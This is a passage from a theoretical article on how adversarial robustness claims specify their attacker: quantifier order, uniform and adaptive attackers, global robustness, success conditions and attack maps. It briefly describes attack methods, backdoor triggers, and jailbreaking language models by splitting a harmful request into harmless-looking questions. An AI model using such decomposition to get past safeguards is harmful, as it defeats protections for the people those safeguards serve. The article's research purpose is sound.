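# Uniform, Non-uniform and Adaptive Attackers in Definitions of Adversarial Robustness

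## What a robustness claim says about its attacker

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, such as a photograph of a road sign, and returns a label, such as "stop" or "give way". Classifiers trained on labelled examples can score very well on ordinary photographs and still fail on copies with changes too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call these copies adversarial examples, and much of the field consists of finding them or trying to guarantee that there are none.

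A robustness guarantee must specify which changes to an input x count as small. It usually does so with a perturbation set B(x, ε), which contains all the inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. In most work, this set is everything within distance ε of x, and ε is the attacker's budget. The same ε allows different changes under different norms (ways of measuring distance). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, counts the norm as part of the specification, along with the radius. The ℓ∞ norm caps the change to each coordinate, so it models many tiny changes at once, while the ℓ2 norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. For an image with 10,000 pixel values, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 lets the attacker alter every value by 0.01. That change has Euclidean length 1, a hundred times what an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 permits.

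Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, call a claim about one given input "local" and a claim about a population of inputs "global". Global claims usually take the form of a probability. Draw an input x with its correct label y from some distribution. The ordinary risk of h is

P[h(x) ≠ y],

and the existential risk of error, also called adversarial risk, is

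P[there is x' in B(x, ε) with h(x') ≠ y].

Since x belongs to its own perturbation set, the existential risk is at least the ordinary risk, and the two are equal at ε = 0. The formula requires the classifier to give x' the label of x, which is reasonable as long as no change within the budget alters the correct label. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) uses the same condition for the defender, whose robust classifier gives the correct label everywhere in B(x, ε) with probability above 0.99 over the draw of x.

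### The attacker inside "there is"

The formula contains only a set and the words "there is", with no attacker. To read it as a statement about security, we have to add one. The one that fits the formula is the existential attacker, who succeeds whenever a harmful perturbation exists, however hard it is to find.

Some papers make the substitution openly. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) defines the attacker as a function that sends each input to a set of inputs. Robustness at x means that every member of that set gets the right label, so the definition involves no search. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) starts from an attack map, a function that sends each input to one chosen substitute, and then assumes that the adversary behind it is "optimal" at every point. The two approaches give the same number if one can always assemble the harmful points into a proper function, which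 in general requires a proof.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that their definitions count a harmful x' even if it is computationally infeasible to find, and assume the attacker has full access to the classifier, the true labelling and the input distribution. According to Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, work on certified robustness has likewise modelled the adversary as computationally unbounded and able to find an adversarial example whenever one exists.

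Existential risk is better suited to showing that a classifier is robust than to showing that it is vulnerable. An existential risk of 3% is a strong guarantee, because no attacker confined to B(x, ε) can push the error rate above 3%, however clever or well informed. An existential risk of 60% is much weaker evidence of vulnerability, because it may be that nobody can find the harmful inputs. For this reason, when Degwekar and colleagues define what it means for a task to be hard to classify robustly, they require an efficient adversary that produces the harmful inputs, and the mere existence of such inputs is not enough.

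Measured figures have the same gap. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no harmful perturbation exists. Since nobody can check this directly, it instead counts the images on which a collection of strong attacks fails to find one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy as defined.

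### "For all" and "there exists"

The statement "for every lock there exists a key that opens it" is true of ordinary locks, and it allows the key to depend on the lock. Swapping the two phrases gives a stronger claim, "there exists a key that opens every lock", which requires someone to pick a single key before seeing any lock.

Attacks on classifiers come in the same two orders. An attack can succeed because for every input x there exists a perturbation δ that makes h err on x + δ. Or it can succeed because there exists one δ that makes h err on x + δ for every x. The second statement implies the first, and the converse fails. With probabilities in place of "every", the existential risk lets the attacker pick the best δ for each x and then averages over x. The other order averages over x for one δ and picks the best δ afterwards. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*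 (2024) defines worst-case robustness to a single perturbation in this second way: for a vector u, let p(u) be the probability that adding u changes the classifier's prediction, and take the largest p(u) over all u within the budget. (It compares the new prediction with the old one and not with the label, which makes no difference on inputs that the classifier got right to begin with.)

The order of the quantifiers also changes how hard a claim is to check. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, sorts security properties of networks by this order. Robustness of a network built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), is a "for all" statement, so one bad input refutes it. A backdoor trigger is a patch that forces a chosen label on whatever input carries it, so its existence is a "there exists, for all" statement, and whoever exhibits a candidate patch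 still has to show that it works on every input. Wurm proves that detecting such triggers, when the patch values come from a finite list, is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above robustness certification. No polynomial number of robustness checks can therefore replace trigger detection, unless the hierarchy of complexity classes to which both problems belong collapses. Additive perturbations within a budget share the extra layer of checking, but the theorem does not carry over to them directly, because a trigger overwrites part of the input while a small perturbation adds to it, and because Wurm leaves open whether the hardness survives when patch values may be any real number.

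### Two points on a line

Let the inputs be single numbers, and let the classifier h(x) be 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. There are two equally likely inputs: 0.5 with label 1, and −0.5 with label 0. The classifier gets both right, so its ordinary risk is 0. The attacker has a budget of ε = 0.6.

The perturbation set of 0.5 runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and the set of −0.5 runs from −1.1 to 0.1, so both cross 0. An input-dependent attacker, who can choose a different perturbation for each input, moves 0.5 to −0.1 and −0.5 to 0.1. The classifier misclassifies both, and the existential risk is 1.

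A fixed-perturbation attacker has to add the same δ to both inputs. Fooling h on 0.5 requires δ ≤ −0.5, and fooling it on −0.5 requires δ > 0.5. No δ meets both conditions, so the best fixed perturbation yields an error rate of 1/2, even with a larger budget. A shift to the left can only change answers from 1 to 0, and a shift to the right can only change them from 0 to 1, so a fixed shift can cause errors on only one label, however many correctly classified points are added to the line.

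The input-dependent attacker need not be the more complicated of the two, because it doesn't need a separate method for each input. One short rule, "move 0.6 towards 0 and past it", produces both attacks. The same line of code would work for a million inputs near 0 as well as for two, even though the perturbation varies from input to input.

### What "uniform" can mean

The word "uniform" can describe an attacker in three ways, and the example separates the first two. The attacker may be uniform over inputs, adding the same perturbation to all of them. It may be a uniform program, meaning one algorithm for inputs of every length. Or it may have one strategy that must succeed against every classifier in a class.

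The terms "uniform" and "non-uniform", as applied to programs, come from complexity theory. A non-uniform program is a family of circuits, one for each input length, and each circuit may have useful facts built in that would take too long to compute. Garg and colleagues restrict the attacker's computing power by limiting circuit size, so their restricted attacker is non-uniform in this sense. A single circuit still handles all inputs of its length and can shift each of them differently, as the one-line rule does. An attacker can therefore be a non-uniform program without being input-dependent, or vice versa.

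A second classifier on the line illustrates what using one strategy against many classifiers involves. Let g(x) = 1 if −0.2 < x < 1, and 0 otherwise, so that g also labels both inputs correctly. The rule that defeated h succeeds against g only on −0.5, because it moves 0.5 to −0.1, where g still equals 1. Shifting both inputs by +0.6 moves 0.5 to 1.1 and −0.5 to 0.1, so g misclassifies both, while h misclassifies only one.

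Now suppose that the attacker must choose a substitute for 0.5 without knowing which classifier is in use. Within reach, h errs only between −0.1 and 0, and g errs only between 1 and 1.1, so no single point works against both. A universal attacker, whose one strategy has to beat every classifier in the class, therefore fails if the strategy sees only the input. A classifier-specific attacker can succeed because it chooses after learning the classifier. A universal attacker that can query the classifier can also succeed, by trying x − 0.6 and x + 0.6 and keeping whichever the classifier gets wrong. This strategy defeats h and g on both inputs.

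Degwekar and colleagues use "universal" to describe a single adversary that works against all efficiently learned classifiers. In "universal adversarial perturbation", the word means a single perturbation for all inputs, so readers have to tell the two meanings apart from context.

"Uniform" also has two uses that are unrelated to the attacker's strategy. Some authors call a budget uniform when it is equal across all features. The "uniform distribution" in the full title of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues means that each string of n bits is equally likely to occur as an input.

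### What the attacker knows, and when

Attackers are commonly labelled white-box or black-box according to what they know. For Dreossi and colleagues, a white-box attacker has access to the model's architecture and may know its parameters, gradients or loss function, while a black-box attacker has only an interface that returns a prediction for each input. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers on image classifiers know, divides this knowledge more finely into four categories: the model, the data, the training process and the defence. Within the model category, it separates static facts, such as the parameters, from the ability to ask the model questions. It also separates attackers who receive a numerical score for each label from those who receive only the winning label, which is all that the two-question attack on h and g needs.

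"Adaptive" describes something else, the order of events. An adaptive attacker chooses after learning something, and the bare word leaves out what.

In the literature on defences, an "adaptive" attacker usually means one that adapts to the defence. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, describes robustness as a game in which the attacker picks a procedure that takes the input, the label and the trained model and returns a perturbed input. The attacker may use information about the defender's training algorithm when picking this procedure.

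The contrast between "oblivious" and "adaptive" comes from the study of online algorithms, which must respond to each request before the next one arrives. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1990 paper by Ben-David and others, whose oblivious adversary "must construct the request sequence in advance". It illustrates the difference with a cache that holds one of two memory pages. An adversary requests pages, and after each miss the algorithm picks at random which page to hold next. An adversary who sees each pick can always request the missing page, causing ten misses in ten rounds. If the adversary must choose all ten requests in advance, the probability of ten misses is 1/1,024.

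Ben-David's oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's description but not its coin flips. An attacker who has studied a defence in full but cannot see its random choices is therefore adaptive in *Position*'s terminology but oblivious in the terminology of online algorithms.

The same thing happens on the number line if the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between h and g. An attacker who sees the result fools the classifier every time. An attacker who commits before the toss still always succeeds on −0.5, because moving it to 0.1 fools both classifiers. On 0.5 this attacker has to guess and succeeds half the time, so the overall success rate is 3/4. The existential formula is therefore ambiguous when the classifier is random, because the risk is 1 if "there is x'" comes after the coin toss and 3/4 if it comes before.

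Adapting to earlier answers is a separate ability. If the defender tosses the coin once and keeps the result, a single query at 1.1 reveals it, since h returns 1 there and g returns 0. If the defender tosses the coin again for every query, earlier answers carry no information about the next toss.

For a fixed classifier, the existential formula settles most of these matters silently and in the attacker's favour, with a fresh perturbation for each input, unlimited computation and complete knowledge. A complete claim states them:

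1. which inputs it covers, with what distance and budget, and what counts as a successful attack;
2. how the attack depends on the input, and whether it may also use the label;
3. whether one perturbation must work on every input;
4. how much the attacker can compute, and whether as a uniform or a non-uniform program;
5. whether the attacker may choose the strategy after learning the classifier, and through what access;
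6. what the attacker sees of the defender's random choices, the data sample and earlier answers before choosing.

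## Choosing which inputs a claim covers and what counts as a successful attack

A robustness claim can be local, covering one input, or averaged over a distribution of inputs, as a bound on the existential risk is. It can also be global in the literal sense of covering every possible input, which requires that

h(x) = h(x') for all inputs x and x' within distance ε of each other.

This looks like the strongest guarantee a defender could offer. Taken literally, it rules out nearly every useful classifier.

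### Why the global claim forces a constant classifier

Suppose inputs are vectors of real numbers, and let a and b be any two of them. We can divide the straight line from a to b into steps no longer than ε. The two ends of each step are inputs within ε of each other, so the claim requires them to have the same label. It follows that h(a) = h(b), and since a and b could be any inputs, h is constant. If a and b are 10 apart and ε is 0.1, this takes 100 steps. A smaller ε requires more steps but leads to the same conclusion.

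The argument works on any connected input space, because short steps can join any two points in it. It fails if the possible inputs form clusters more than ε apart, because no step can cross the gap.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the result for real-valued inputs and extend it to discrete ones. If the budget counts how many features the attacker changes, a budget below 1 allows no changes, so the claim is empty. With a budget of 1, a series of single-feature changes connects any two inputs, so again only constant classifiers qualify.

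They also conclude that competition results in which networks were declared locally robust must be wrong, but their own example shows that this goes too far. They train a classifier on five numbers, with label 0 for 0, 0.3 and 0.4 and label 1 for 0.7 and 1. The learned classifier switches labels at about 0.6946. It is locally robust at 0.7 for any ε below 0.0054, even though it is not locally robust at 0.6946 for any ε. A claim of local robustness at 0.7 can therefore be correct, but checking the five training points would not show that the classifier is robust everywhere.

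Checking inputs as they arrive can also miss violations. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) compares the global condition with a run-time version that applies only to pairs of inputs the classifier has received. A globally robust classifier always passes the run-time check, but a classifier that passes can still violate the global condition on a pair it has not received.

### Two ways to rescue it

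One repair is to exempt inputs on which the classifier is unsure. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the condition only to inputs that the network classifies with confidence of at least δ, and then looks for the smallest δ at which the condition holds. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) takes a similar approach and assumes that a good network has low confidence near its decision boundary. The argument that walks from a to b no longer works, because the walk can pass through low-confidence inputs, where labels may change.

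A confidence threshold can be so high that the guarantee covers no inputs. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searches for the minimal threshold on Adult, a dataset of census records, with each numerical feature encoded as bits. When the attacker may flip four or five bits per feature, no valid input produces the confidence that the search returns, which suggests that the guarantee applies to no possible record.

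The other repair lets the classifier abstain. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, require only that two inputs within ε never receive different labels when the network answers on both. Their network computes a score yᵢ for each label i, and a constant Kᵢ bounds how much that score can change per unit of distance. If j is the winning label, the network answers only when

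yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r for every other label i.

Moving the input by r then cannot raise another label's score above j's. Setting r to ε/2 gives the global guarantee for ε. Two inputs within ε of each other have a midpoint within ε/2 of both, so if the network returns a label for both inputs, both labels must match the one the underlying classifier gives the midpoint.

A network that always abstains meets this condition, so Leino and colleagues also report how often their network gives a correct answer with the guarantee. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it does so 63% of the time for an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. The global claim needs an average like this to show whether the classifier is useful. It also needs a rule for whether causing the network to abstain counts as a successful attack, because an attacker can still push an input into the margin where it abstains. An attacker who wants to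 keep a legitimate user out of a building may count that as a success.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several competing definitions of global robustness and concludes that the field still lacks a precise one. Readers should therefore check which exemption makes a "globally robust" claim possible.

### What an average hides

Suppose that a classifier has an existential risk of 1%. An attacker who receives one random input has a 1% chance of getting a vulnerable one. With k independent random inputs, the chance of getting at least one is

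1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is about 63% for k = 100 and 95% for k = 300. To hold an attacker with 300 tries below 5%, the defender would need an existential risk of about 0.017%. An attacker who may choose the input, and can work out beforehand which ones are vulnerable, needs a single try.

Whether the 1% is acceptable therefore depends on how many tries the system allows and how much one success is worth to the attacker. A website that bans users after one forbidden upload faces a risk close to 1% per user, whereas a spam filter has to handle people who can send millions of messages.

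*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the "test set attack", a version of repeated tries that involves no perturbation. The attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence the paper surveyed had some ordinary test error, so the attack works against all of them. Many of the defences also raised the ordinary error rate, making the classifier easier to beat this way than it was without the defence.

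An average also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. If stop signs make up 1% of a test set, and an attacker can fool a classifier on every stop sign but on nothing else, the classifier's existential risk is 1%. A claim about stop signs therefore has to use a distribution that contains only stop signs.

### Three conditions for success

Diochnos and colleagues find three different conditions for a successful attack in the literature. Write c(x) for the correct label of x. The attacker wins under

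- the corrupted-instance condition if h(x') ≠ c(x), so that x' gets a label other than the correct one for x;
- the error-region condition if h(x') ≠ c(x'), so that x' gets the wrong label for x' itself;
- the prediction-change condition if h(x') ≠ h(x), so that the classifier's answer changes, whether or not either answer is correct.

The existential risk defined earlier uses the corrupted-instance condition. The global claim uses prediction change, so a constant classifier can satisfy it while being wrong about half the inputs. All three conditions agree when h is right about x and no change within the budget alters the correct label.

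These conditions give different results on the number line of the previous section, where h outputs 1 above 0 and the inputs are 0.5 and −0.5. If the correct label also switches at 0, then h is never wrong. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can move each input across 0, which counts as a success on both inputs under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change conditions. Under the error-region condition the attacker succeeds on neither, because h labels the moved points correctly.

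Suppose instead that the correct label switches at −0.2 and the budget is cut to 0.45. The attacker can't move either input across 0, so h's answers stay fixed and the corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks are both 0. But the attacker can move −0.5 to −0.1, where the correct label is 1 and h still answers 0, so the error-region risk is 1/2. Either the corrupted-instance risk or the error-region risk can therefore be the larger of the two.

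Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, but call the corrupted-instance condition "constant in the ball" and the error-region condition "exact in the ball". They favour the error-region condition. Their main example is parity, where the correct label of a bit string is 1 if a chosen set of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit in that set changes the correct label, so a classifier that computes parity perfectly has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 against an attacker who can flip one bit.

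A classifier that ignores its input can have a lower corrupted-instance risk than the correct rule. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that on uniformly random strings, a constant answer has a risk of only 1/2 for parity. It proves a similar result for monotone conjunctions, rules that label a string 1 when every bit on some list equals 1. With three bits on the list and one flip allowed, the correct rule has a risk of 1/2 and the constant answer 0 has a risk of 1/8, so a learner minimising this risk would choose the constant answer over the correct rule.

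The corrupted-instance condition is easier to evaluate in practice, however, because it needs only the classifier and a labelled example. The error-region condition also needs the correct labels of all the nearby inputs, which nobody has collected. The thesis recommends choosing the condition to suit the problem. A small change will not turn a photograph of a boat into one of a dog, so the corrupted-instance condition is reasonable there. But a little extra ink can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a claim that covers such changes needs the error-region condition.

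### How far the conditions diverge

Diochnos and colleagues measured the divergence for monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings of 100 bits. They defined robustness as the average number of bits an attacker must change to succeed. They trained classifiers with FIND-S, an algorithm that starts with the conjunction of all 100 bits and removes a bit whenever a training example with label 1 has a 0 in that position.

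When the correct list has 20 bits, only about one random string in a million has label 1. The 7,232 training examples almost never include such a string, so FIND-S keeps all 100 bits. The resulting classifier almost always outputs 0, which is almost always correct.

To make this classifier answer 1, an attacker has to change every 0 in the string to a 1, which takes about 50 changes. Its robustness is therefore about 50 under both the prediction-change and the corrupted-instance conditions. But changing only the zeros on the correct list, which takes about 10 changes, makes the correct label 1 while the classifier still answers 0. Its error-region robustness is therefore about 10, a fifth of its robustness under the other two conditions.

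Diochnos and colleagues prove the same pattern. Prediction-change robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the length of the learned list, and corrupted-instance robustness also grows in proportion to |h|. Error-region robustness grows with the length of the shorter list, learned or correct, unless the two are identical.

When the correct list had one to eight bits, FIND-S learned it exactly. The error-region robustness is then infinite, since there are no errors to reach, while the prediction-change formula gives about 4 bits for a list of eight. The size of the gap also depends on the learner. A different algorithm learned lists shorter than the correct one and gave nearly equal values under all three conditions once the correct list had 20 bits or more.

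### A bound that applies to every classifier

Diochnos and colleagues also prove a limit on error-region robustness that holds for any classifier and any correct labelling when inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. If the ordinary error is 0.01, an attacker can raise it to 0.5 by changing at most 1.52√n bits of each input. This bound holds for every n, and it falls to 1.17√n in the limit of large n. For 10,000-bit strings, the first bound is 152 bits, about 1.5% of the string.

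In the proof, the classifier gets 1% of all strings wrong. An attacker who can change r bits succeeds from every string within r bits of a misclassified one, so the attacker's success depends on how fast the set of misclassified strings grows as its neighbours are added. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the smallest boundary a set of a given size can have, shows that the slowest-growing sets are Hamming balls, which contain all the strings within some number of bits of a centre.

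A ball centred on the all-zeros string that holds 1% of the strings contains those with fewer than about n/2 − 1.16√n ones, because the number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2. Adding neighbours 1.16√n times moves the edge of the ball to n/2, so that it holds half of all strings. Any other set of errors grows at least as fast.

Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether an efficient attacker can achieve the bound, and note that the bound does not cover image distributions.

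Gourdeau and colleagues get a negative result with a much smaller attack budget than Diochnos and colleagues do, because they ask about learning. Diochnos and colleagues take a classifier with some errors and let the attacker magnify them, whereas Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a learner can find a classifier with low error-region risk from a number of random examples polynomial in n. For monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings, they prove that a learner can do this when the attacker's budget is O(log n), and that no learner can when the budget grows faster than log n.

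Without assumptions about the distribution, an attacker can defeat the learner by flipping a single bit. Suppose that the first two bits of every string in the data are equal, and that the correct label is either the first bit or the second. The examples look the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which rule is correct, however much data it has. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any answer the learner gives is wrong under one of them. For at least one of the rules, the learner's expected error-region risk is 1/2 or more. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every nontrivial class of rules. Whether robust learning is possible can therefore depend on the winning condition, since the thesis also cites work from 2019 that gives guarantees for any distribution under the corrupted-instance condition.

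### Attackers who ignore the starting input

All of these definitions give the attacker an input x and require x' to stay close to it. Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers rarely face this restriction. Security papers often justify it by saying that the change must go unnoticed, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers need an imperceptible change, and found no compelling example. They classify attackers by what an attacker may submit.

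| What the attacker may submit | Who supplies the starting input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can see | The data distribution | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content | The data distribution | A pirated boxing match, cropped to escape detection |
| Any input that looks genuine | The attacker | A disguise that does not alarm the guards |
| Any input with the required content | The attacker | Spam or working malware |
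| Anything | The attacker | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of the pirated match know that the picture has changed and don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. The stop sign is a popular example in the literature, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker could cover it with a bag or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

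They also tested an MNIST defence that was trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 and that nobody had broken within that limit. Their attack could change background pixels by any amount but left the digit readable. It reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This took a median of six queries to find an error and required no access to the model's internals.

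On this view, the existential attacker is too weak because it can search only B(x, ε), however thoroughly, while the attacker being modelled can also use inputs outside it. The separate complaint that the existential attacker is too strong concerns its unlimited computing power.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this in the paper. His co-authors treat a higher test error as a security loss. He replies that ordinary test sets do not represent deployment either, and that designers should weigh error on ordinary inputs against error under attack by how often they expect an attacker. In one evaluation he cites, a defended model was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

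The usual reply to the broader objection is that a robust classifier must at least resist small changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call this a "necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness". If small changes preserve an input's content, an attacker who may submit anything that preserves the content can use them, so a classifier that fails on small changes also fails against this attacker.

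The reply is sound when the wider set of options contains B(x, ε), but it doesn't always. For example, a small change to the features of a malware file may stop the malware from working. Even when the set does contain B(x, ε), better robustness to small changes does not always improve security. A defence that lowers the existential risk from 60% to 40% but raises the ordinary error from 1% to 5% helps an attacker who uses the test set attack. The necessary condition is best used to reject classifiers that fail it, and a security claim needs further evidence about the attackers the system will actually meet.

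### When any input may be an attack

Rando and colleagues argue that the reason for tying the attacker to a starting input x no longer applies to language models. With an image classifier, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer, so a different output does not show that the classifier failed. Researchers therefore required the attacker's input x' to be close to x, as a proxy for still showing a cat. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The model should not produce such content for any input, so the attacker needs no starting input and may use any text.

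This turns the guarantee into a different kind of global claim, that no input produces a harmful output. The walk from a to b does not make this claim trivial, because the model may give different answers to different inputs as long as none is harmful. But a model that refuses every request satisfies the claim, just as a classifier that always abstains satisfies the condition of Leino and colleagues, so a measure of usefulness is again needed. An averaged claim is harder to state than before, because no natural distribution describes what attackers will type.

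What counts as a successful attack has also become vaguer. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often ask another language model to judge the output, which complicates testing. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text. The output is harmful, but the attacker already had the text, so the attack reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. Some attackers can also retrain the model. This would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain one to be inaccurate, but a retrained language model may give the attacker information that the original withheld.

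Some researchers think that the new problem is conceptually simpler, because a system only has to prevent certain outputs rather than get every label right. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers afterwards. No single output is then harmful, so a guarantee about individual outputs would hold even though the attacker gets the answer to the harmful request.

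## Writing the attack as a function of the input

A classifier is vulnerable everywhere if for every input x there is a harmful x' in B(x, ε). This holds exactly when there is a single attack map T that sends each x to a harmful member of B(x, ε). Given T, we can take x' = T(x). Conversely, if every x has a harmful x', we can define T by choosing one for each x. Logicians call such a T a Skolem function, after Thoralf Skolem, who introduced the idea in 1920, and call the rewriting Skolemization.

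According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic*, a Skolem function gives the object behind "there is" as a function of the values that "for all" ranges over. If "there is" comes first, the object does not depend on those values, and the Skolem function is a constant. The fixed-perturbation attacker's δ is such a constant, since it is the same for every x. The entry illustrates the difference with continuity. A function is continuous if, for every point and every tolerance, there is a distance within which its value changes by less than the tolerance. It is uniformly continuous if, for each tolerance, the same distance works at every point. "Uniform" has the same meaning in "uniform over inputs".

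### A table for finitely many inputs

With finitely many inputs, T can be written as a table. Suppose the inputs are two-bit strings, the classifier outputs 1 only for 11, and all four of its answers are correct. The attacker may flip one bit.

| Input x | Label y | Harmful members of B(x, ε) | T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | none | 00 |
| 01 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 01 and 10 | 01 |

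No single flip fools the classifier on 00, so T maps that string to itself. It maps each of the other strings to a harmful substitute. If the four strings are equally likely, T causes an error with probability 3/4, which equals the existential risk. The last row has two harmful substitutes, and T could use either, so the best attack map need not be unique.

Nobody can fill in infinitely many rows one at a time. A rule such as "take the smallest harmful x'" defines T for every x at once, provided a smallest one always exists. Without a rule, the existence of T depends on the axiom of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives one version of the axiom: "every relation contains a function having the same domain". Here the relation pairs each x with all of its harmful substitutes, and T keeps one pair for each x.

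### What else the map may depend on

The existential attacker picks x' after both x and y are drawn, so T may depend on the label too. This matters when the same input can occur with different labels. Suppose that 01 sometimes has label 1, as an ambiguous handwritten digit might. The classifier outputs 0 on 01, which is already wrong if the label is 1, so the best attack leaves the string alone. If the label is 0, the best attack moves it to 11. A map that depends only on the string must do the same thing in both cases, so if the two labels are equally likely for 01, it succeeds there half the time, while a map T(x, y) always succeeds.

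If every input has only one possible label, we can write T as a function of x alone. The label is then built into the table, so an attacker who wants to use T still needs to know the label or work it out.

T may also depend on the classifier. If we replace the classifier in the table with one that outputs the first bit, and keep the labels, then 10 becomes a harmful substitute for 00, which the old table does not include. The existential formula describes one classifier at a time, so it allows a different table for each.

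Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, write the attack as a map T_h that depends on both the model h and the example (x, y). It sends (x, y) to (x*, y), where x* is the allowed input on which h has the largest loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. Applying T_h to examples drawn from the data distribution gives a new distribution, called the push-forward. The adversarial risk of h under the original distribution equals its ordinary risk under the push-forward.

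The new distribution changes with h, so this does not reduce robust learning to ordinary learning, whose standard theory assumes a fixed distribution. Tu and colleagues therefore bound the risk by the worst case over all distributions within a certain distance of the original, a set that includes the new distribution for every h. In defining x*, they take for granted that some allowed input has the largest loss and that the choices for different inputs form a function whose average loss is well defined.

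### Four ways to write the average

Let ℓ(x', y) be the loss of a fixed classifier on x' when the label is y. The attacker's best average loss could mean the average of the worst loss at each input, or the highest average loss achievable by a single map T that sends each (x, y) to an attacked input T(x, y). The first is never smaller than the second, because T(x, y) is one of the candidates included in the worst case at (x, y). Whether the two are equal depends on whether a single map can do nearly as well as the worst case at every input.

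The map T must also be measurable, which the axiom of choice does not guarantee. That is, whenever a region has a probability, the set of inputs that T sends into it must have one too. Suppose that x − ε and x + ε are both harmful for every x. A map could choose between them according to whether x belongs to some set that has no well-defined probability. It would succeed on every input, but the probability that it moves an input to the right would be undefined, and the altered inputs would have no distribution.

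Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare four definitions from the literature:

- R_sup, the pointwise supremum, is the average over (x, y) of the supremum of ℓ(x', y) over x' in B(x, ε). The supremum is the least number that no loss in the set exceeds.
- R_F uses transport maps. The attacker picks one measurable map for each label, which may move inputs by at most ε, and R_F is the supremum of the average loss over all such choices.
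- R_K uses Markov kernels, which are randomized maps. For each x and y the attacker picks a probability distribution over B(x, ε) and draws x' from it.
- R_Γ uses ∞-Wasserstein balls. For each label, the attacker replaces the distribution of inputs with another one at an ∞-Wasserstein distance of at most ε.

The ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞ measures how far inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is at most ε exactly when the two distributions have a coupling, a joint distribution of pairs (x, x'), in which x and x' are within ε of each other with probability 1. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally describes this as perturbing each point by at most ε.

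The finite-order distances W_p limit only an average of how far inputs move. With a W₁ budget of 0.1, an attacker may leave 90% of the inputs unchanged and move the other 10% by a full unit. A guarantee against all distributions in a W₁ ball therefore covers the usual attacker with the same ε and many others. Tu and colleagues use such a ball, so they get an upper bound on the adversarial risk rather than its exact value.

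The definitions lead at once to

R_F ≤ R_K ≤ R_Γ.

The first inequality holds because a map is a kernel that puts all its probability on one point. The second holds because a kernel that stays within the budget produces a coupling of the old and new distributions.

Pydi and Jog (2019) had already proved, in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, that the second inequality is an equality under mild conditions. Given a new distribution within W∞ distance ε, they take a coupling that moves no point further than ε and use the conditional distribution of x' given each x. These conditional distributions form a kernel with the same average loss.

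A map cannot always produce the same distribution of altered inputs as a kernel. Suppose that every input is 0, and that the attacker wants half of the altered inputs at −ε and half at ε. A kernel can send 0 to each point with probability 1/2, but a map has to send 0 to a single point. If the map sends 0 to whichever of the two points has the larger loss, its average loss is at least as large as the kernel's. Equality between R_F and the other quantities requires only that some map achieves nearly the best average loss, even if maps cannot produce every distribution.

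### Why one map suffices for errors

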